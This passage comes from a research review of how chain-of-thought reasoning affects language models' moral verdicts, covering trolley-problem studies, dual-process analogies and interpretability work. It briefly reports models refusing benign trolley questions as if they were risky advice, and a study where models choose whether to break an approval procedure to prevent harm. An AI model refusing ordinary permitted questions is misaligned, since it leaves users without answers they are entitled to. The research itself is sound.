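| | Any theories | One theory |
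|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free form | 53.8% | 54.0% |

The steps helped only when models could choose their theories, which suggests that the content of the steps mattered. But the one-theory results are averaged over five theories. One of those theories treats morality as a bargain between self-interested people, and requiring a model to apply it to every question could by itself lower accuracy. Also, four of the six models are reasoning models, which can reason privately before they write the visible steps.

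### Whether the change is for the better

Reasoning can change a verdict without improving it. In the scenarios about temptation, the option that followed the rule was almost always the less harmful one, so better judgment and simple obedience would lead to the same choice. Reblitz-Richardson therefore had Claude and GPT write 270 scenarios in which following a written approval procedure lets someone who isn't there suffer a loss. He kept the 264 in which two rater models agreed that following the procedure was the more harmful choice. The tested model can follow the procedure, openly depart from it to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which follows the rule but doesn't prevent the loss in time.

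Reasoning still made the protective departure from the procedure less likely, by 0.076 in OLMo-3 and 0.050 in Llama-3.1. OLMo-3 shifted toward following the procedure, and Llama-3.1 toward contacting the approver. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model, chose the departure in 54% of scenarios without reasoning and 25% with it. In 44 scenarios, reasoning switched its choice directly between following the procedure and departing from it, and in 42 of those it switched to following the procedure.

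A model that weighs harm should be less drawn to a rule when following it causes harm, although reasonable people can defend keeping to a procedure despite some harm, since the person who makes an exception may be wrong. OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B were not detectably less drawn to the rule in such cases, so their written reasoning could be a heuristic that finds the stated rule and follows it. Llama-3.1 may have given the harm some weight, because its shift toward the rule was only about a seventh as large as in the scenarios about temptation, though the two sets of scenarios also differ in other ways.

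Reasoning can also pass on bias from the prompt. In earlier experiments, it weakened some effects of distractors and answer formats but strengthened the effect of biased examples. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) found that when models followed a misleading moral suggestion, 81.6% of their reasoning had incorporated it.

Huang and colleagues used a scoring model to divide 100 points among five ethical theories for each reasoning step by GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The top-scoring theory changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout only 16 to 18% of the reasoning chains. Such frequent changes might look like a search for convenient arguments.

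But anyone who weighs a duty against an outcome has to consider both. The third step also told models to look at the case from multiple perspectives. A leading theory typically received only about 35 points, so a slight change of emphasis could count as a switch.

It is also unclear how many of the switches made sense. The scoring model gave Llama-3.3-70B's chains an average of 0.191 out of 1 for justified transitions. The 17.7% of chains without a switch automatically received a 1, so the rest must have averaged about 0.02. But human annotators called the switches logically justified in 94% of 90 judgments. To learn whether a switch contributed to the verdict, researchers would have to remove or change that step and have the model answer again.

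### Where the findings conflict

The type of task explains some of the disagreement. The navigation model depended heavily on its written reasoning, while the choice to call a tool was often predictable before the model wrote anything. Navigation and tool use usually have a right answer, determined by the image or the list of tools. Many moral dilemmas don't, so neither result shows how much a moral verdict depends on written reasoning.

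Studies of moral choices also conflict. Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning brought actions closer to a model's own judgment, but he cites work by Rakshit and colleagues in which reasoning alone didn't align actions with a model's stated values. That work measured broad values and free-text actions, without a filler condition. Samway and colleagues found that asking ordinary models to reason first made their reasons less focused on outcomes. But five of the six reasoning models they tested gave more outcome-based reasons than similar ordinary models, so results from prompted reasoning may not carry over to models trained to reason.

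The most informative interventions on moral reasoning used open models with at most 30 billion parameters. The open models generally became more honest as they reasoned for longer. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial reasoning model, also became more honest with reasoning, but the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. This could mean that switching reasoning on matters more in Gemini than what it then writes.

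Some companies don't reveal the reasoning of their leading commercial models, so outsiders can't easily edit it to test whether it changes the verdict. OpenAI's API, for instance, doesn't provide the raw chain of thought, so *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* had to rely on explanations that the GPT models wrote for the reader. Those explanations came before the answer, but they may differ from the private reasoning that led to it.

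## How far the two-process account fits models

A model that writes a chain of thought before it answers can look like a person who stops to think instead of going with a gut feeling. Psychologists often call the fast process System 1 and the slow one System 2, and computer scientists have borrowed the names. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) describes language models as evolving from System 1 toward System 2. If the comparison holds for moral questions, we can use research on people to predict how models will behave.

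### The analogy as an argument

1. People have a fast, intuitive process and a slow, controlled one, and the slow one favors utilitarian verdicts.
2. A model's immediate answer comes from something like the fast process.
3. A chain of thought works like the slow process.
4. So a model should give more utilitarian verdicts when it reasons first.

The first premise is Greene's theory, whose most disputed part is the link between slow thinking and utilitarian verdicts. If that link doesn't hold in people, a model that became more utilitarian through reasoning would be less like them.

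Researchers often assume the second premise in their methods. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) compares a prompt that asks only for a moral label with one that asks for reasoning first, and treats the label given without reasoning as the model's "immediate interpretation". The evidence for the second and third premises comes mostly from outside ethics. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites studies in which earlier models made the same mistakes as people who answer intuitively, and adds that reasoning models seem less prone to some of them. *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which newer models made fewer such mistakes.

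Those studies used questions with right answers. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. That answer is a recognizable sign of a shortcut, but refusing to push a man off a footbridge is not, because someone could refuse on instinct or after long thought.

### Where models differ from people

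In Greene's theory, the fast process is an emotional reaction, and a model has no body to react with. This matters less than it seems, because models have internal patterns for emotion concepts that can change their behavior, and Cushman's version of the theory needs only stored values for actions. Post-training could create similar values by rewarding a model for refusing to endorse violence. But the reward would attach to what the model writes, not to pushing people, so the model might refuse because it has learned to avoid giving risky advice.

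The human evidence from response times has no counterpart in a model's immediate answers. People usually take longer to choose when they are torn between two answers, but a model does nearly the same amount of computation for each token, so an immediate "yes" takes no longer in a hard case than in an easy one. Any conflict shows only in the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. A reasoning model, however, can write more when a case is hard.

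A model's immediate answer may not be intuitive. Saim and Jiang point out that the people who wrote the training text used both intuition and deliberation in their judgments. That text includes decades of philosophy about trolley problems, and a model can reproduce its conclusions in a single pass. Madur similarly warns that models may have memorized the philosophers' consensus on his test cases.

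Finally, the same network produces both immediate answers and chains of thought, with no second system taking over when a model starts to reason. It generates each token in the same way, except that in a chain of thought its input includes the earlier steps. A chain of thought could still be deliberation, since human deliberation may also consist of many quick steps. But Greene's theory is about a controlled process that overrides an automatic one, and nothing in a model's design makes it form an intuitive verdict and then override it.

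### Trolley verdicts that depended on the prompt

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked whether smarter models were becoming more utilitarian, and their results seemed to confirm the two-process account's prediction. The reasoning model o1-mini endorsed pulling the lever in the switch case 99.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought. In the footbridge case, o1-mini endorsed pushing the man 40.1% of the time, while GPT-4o never did.

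In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 with four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, two of them reasoning models. The original prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked how many people would die. Himmelreich then tested a version that described the case instead of naming it, and another that asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers, with 100 tries per cell.

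| | Named, "Should I?" | Described, "Should I?" | Named, "Is it permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switch** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 |
| **Footbridge** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 5 | 43 | 9 |

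In the switch case, the difference between reasoning models and other models disappears with either new wording. GPT-4o's figure was 14%, but 21% of its replies were refusals and another 48% discussed the problem without choosing. Himmelreich concludes that the request for advice triggered safety refusals unrelated to any moral objection to pulling the lever.

That explanation is incomplete. The described version also includes "Should I?", and GPT-4o answered "yes" every time. When the prompt named the problem and asked "Should *you* pull the lever?", the model almost always gave a clear answer, but 59% of its answers were "no". Even with the original wording, it gave 14 clear "yes" answers and 17 clear "no" answers. So refusals hid some of GPT-4o's verdicts, but its verdicts also changed with the wording. In some replies, GPT-4o asked which version of the problem the user meant, so leaving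 out the description may have mattered more than asking for advice.

Himmelreich also cites GPT-4o-mini, which answered "yes" without reasoning, as evidence against the prediction. This is weak evidence, because the model still answered "yes" 91% of the time when the question was reversed so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone. The two reasoning models passed that test.

The footbridge result partly held up. When the prompt described the case, both reasoning models often endorsed pushing, and the other two never did. With the original prompt, however, o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time and o3 55%, so counting only "yes" answers to that prompt would have shown almost no difference between the models. In the 2025 data, o1-mini sometimes treated the footbridge case as a real crisis and suggested mental health services.

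GPT-4o's answers also varied by date. It answered "yes" to the original switch prompt 30% of the time on March 5 and 14% on March 14, although the model version and prompt were the same. Himmelreich suspects a change in the software around the model, such as a safety filter.

### The same model with and without reasoning

OpenAI's reasoning models were trained differently from GPT-4o and also write a chain of thought, so even the footbridge difference may not come from reasoning. Madur avoids this problem by comparing five models with reasoning on and off. Across 100 scenarios, reasoning changed the majority verdict in 1% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since three tries at the same setting could disagree on as many as 7 of the 100 scenarios.

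The models also named the ethical theory behind each answer. The share of answers they called utilitarian rose by about five percentage points in DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 and stayed about the same in the other three. None of the changes was statistically significant. Claude reasoned only briefly, so its result is weak evidence about longer reasoning. For the other models, a large general shift toward utilitarian verdicts looks unlikely, though a shift limited to cases like the footbridge could be too small to detect in the totals.

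The label changed more often than the verdict in all five models, in 9 to 19% of scenarios. The models chose among six labels but only two verdicts, so the label could more easily change by chance. The difference therefore may not mean that reasoning mostly supplies new justifications, as Haidt thought it did in people.

Other experiments have produced mixed results. Samway and colleagues found that models saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first, as Greene would predict. In Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios about harmful procedures, reasoning made small open models less willing to break a rule to prevent a loss, contrary to Greene's prediction.

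A tendency to act can also look like utilitarianism. Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and two small open models. Moral norms influenced all three more than consequences did, but R1 was more inclined to act. In most sacrificial dilemmas, the utilitarian answer requires action, so a model with R1's tendency could choose it more often without giving more weight to the number of lives.

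### Features labeled fast and slow

Two processes might also be detectable inside a model. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that affect sharing in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The model played the dictator game, in which a player receives 100 units of money and decides how much to give a stranger. It gave 49.1% on average when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. The researchers selected 2,048 sparse autoencoder features that differed consistently between the two prompts.

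They then sorted the features by the questions that activated them. Their "System 1" questions covered stereotypes, the tone of film reviews and popular misconceptions. Their "System 2" questions were math problems and other tasks with several steps. For each feature, they calculated

D = (n₂ − n₁) / (n₂ + n₁),

where n₂ is the number of System 2 questions that activated the feature and n₁ the number of System 1 questions. A feature that was active on 40 System 2 questions and 10 System 1 questions has a D of 0.6. After removing features that were rarely active, the researchers labeled the third with the highest scores System 2 and the third with the lowest System 1.

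Replacing the System 2 features' activity under the generous prompt with their activity under the selfish prompt reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. The same replacement reduced giving by only 1.0 point for the System 1 features and 0.6 points for random unclassified features. The System 2 features therefore affect sharing.

The experiment doesn't show that System 2 features are slow or deliberate. The researchers took the model's gift from its next-token probabilities, so both groups of features acted in a single pass, before the model had written anything. System 2 features were also more common in layers 21 to 26, and System 1 features in layers 13 to 20. Later layers are closer to the answer, which may account for some of the difference in effect between the two groups.

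The topic of the questions is another possible explanation. Features related to fairness, most of which fell into the System 2 group, made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely. Those words are also common in math problems, and dividing 100 units is simple arithmetic. As a check, the researchers steered the model along a direction built from both groups while it answered three arithmetic trick questions, and its answers hardly changed. This shows that the direction doesn't change numbers in general, but it doesn't show what the System 2 features respond to.

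Zhang and colleagues say the labels are descriptive and don't imply human-like processes. To justify stronger labels, they could compare questions that have the same topic and numbers and differ only in how many steps the answer takes.

### Saving effort for high stakes

People don't think equally hard about everything, and it would often be wasteful if they did. According to one theory, they follow simple rules when little is at stake and switch to more demanding methods when a mistake would have serious consequences. In *Resource-rational moral judgment* (2024), Wu, Ren and colleagues tested this theory on 200 people and three language models that are now old.

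In one scenario, a doctor at an urgent care clinic has ten patients in line, and the first is not the sickest. The doctor can follow a simple rule, first come, first served, or use the more demanding method of comparing everyone's symptoms. In the high-stakes version, all the patients are sicker, but the gap between the first patient and the sickest is the same. The table shows how acceptable each choice seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

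| | Treat the first in line: low → high stakes | Treat someone else: low → high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 → 4.0 | 4.2 → 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.4 → 4.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2.0 → 2.1 | 6.5 → 6.3 |

GPT-3.5 also showed no significant effect, but it often gave no rating. GPT-4's ratings moved in the same direction as people's. But when asked whom the doctor should treat first, GPT-4 always chose the first person in line, whatever the stakes.

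In a second scenario, a stranger offers a man named Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint his neighbors' front doors blue without asking them. People rated taking the larger offer as more acceptable (5.3, compared with 4.4 for the smaller one). GPT-4 did too, but the difference was smaller. Mixtral's rating rose from 3.5 to 5.1.

Wu and colleagues infer the method of reasoning from the verdict, and GPT-4's ratings show why this is risky. The model had to answer with a single number, so it could not spend more effort on the high-stakes version. The higher stakes must have changed its ratings in some other way, and the simplest explanation is that the model gave more weight to the patients' symptoms. The same could be true of people, since someone who always compares symptoms might reasonably care more about a gap in severity when lives are in danger.

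Reasoning models allow a better test because researchers can count the tokens they write. If models deliberate more when the stakes are high, they should write more tokens for a high-stakes case than for an equally hard low-stakes one. Cutting the extra reasoning should then make their verdicts follow the simple rule again.

### People and models on the same dilemmas

If an immediate answer works like human intuition, models that answer without much reasoning should accept indirect harm and reject direct harm more often than people who have time to think. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* partly fits this prediction. It compares ChatGPT's and Claude Sonnet's answers to 12 dilemmas with those of Iranians who speak Persian and at least one other language. Both models refused to push the man off the footbridge, while 35 to 50% of people were willing to, depending on the language of the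 question. When the models could push, flip a switch or do nothing, both flipped the switch.

Other answers fit the account less well. Both models endorsed taking their own son off a ventilator to save five other patients, as did just over half of the people, even though this harm is very direct and personal. But in a similar case about an unrelated young man, both models rated reducing his oxygen, a less direct way to save the five, above taking him off the ventilator. They also gave torture very low ratings, even when it was meant to find kidnapped children.

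An aversion to direct harm explains the footbridge and torture answers, but safety training explains them equally well. The researchers tested the models through their public websites and didn't control the settings, so we don't know how much either model reasoned. The answers also varied by version, with ChatGPT 4 and 5 making the same choice 82.4% of the time and Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 doing so 70.6% of the time.

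People sometimes give more utilitarian answers in a foreign language, perhaps because it stirs less emotion. In this study's sample, 32.5% of people rated torture "not at all moral" in Persian and 23.5% in English, but the footbridge answers were nearly the same in both languages. Testing models for this effect would be useful. A model did not learn fear or shame in a native language, so if its verdicts showed the same pattern, the most likely source would be differences between the texts in each language.

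### One process or borrowed verdicts

A model might have a single evaluative process that works with varying amounts of information. An immediate answer would then be a quick estimate, and a chain of thought would add facts and comparisons before the same process ran again. Small open models use the same components to evaluate things as different as cruelty and hedges, which fits this idea. o3-mini's steady answers in the switch case also fit it, but o3's changing answers about the footbridge don't.

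This account predicts something different from Greene's theory. Let L be the log-odds that a model accepts a sacrifice when it answers at once. If reasoning brings in a second process that favors utilitarian verdicts, the log-odds should become L + u, where u is positive. If reasoning lets one process reach a firmer view, they should become k × L, where k is greater than 1. With invented values of u = 1 and k = 2, the probabilities are:

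| Immediate answer | Second process adds u | One process multiplies by k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The two accounts disagree about cases where the model leans against the sacrifice, so those are the cases to test; they agree where it already leans toward it. Huang's results for two small open models look more like multiplication, because reasoning roughly doubled how sharply their answers followed their ratings. But reasoning could also have changed the ratings, which is where a utilitarian shift would show up. Even a single process could reverse the model's verdict if reasoning uncovers a fact the model had missed.

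A model might also imitate people's verdicts without sharing either of their processes. Writers who carefully set out their reasons may more often reach utilitarian conclusions, and a model could learn that pattern. It would then become more utilitarian as it reasoned, as the analogy predicts, even though it had no intuition to override. Imitation would explain only where the verdicts come from, so the model could still compute them all with a single process.

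Researchers could test for imitation by training two copies of a small model on different sets of essays. Authors who reason at length would end up defending rules in one set and the best outcome in the other. Both sets would contain the same mix of short, unexplained verdicts. If reasoning about unfamiliar cases then moved each copy toward the view argued for in its training essays, the direction of the shift would come from the text rather than from reasoning itself.

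Researchers could apply the logic of the brain damage studies to models by looking for components whose removal changes a model's immediate verdicts but not its reasoned ones, and for others with the opposite effect. Finding both would be good evidence for two processes. A single process would be more likely if removing the same few attention heads weakened both kinds of verdict equally. Liga and colleagues removed attention heads from 14 small models but measured only immediate answers.
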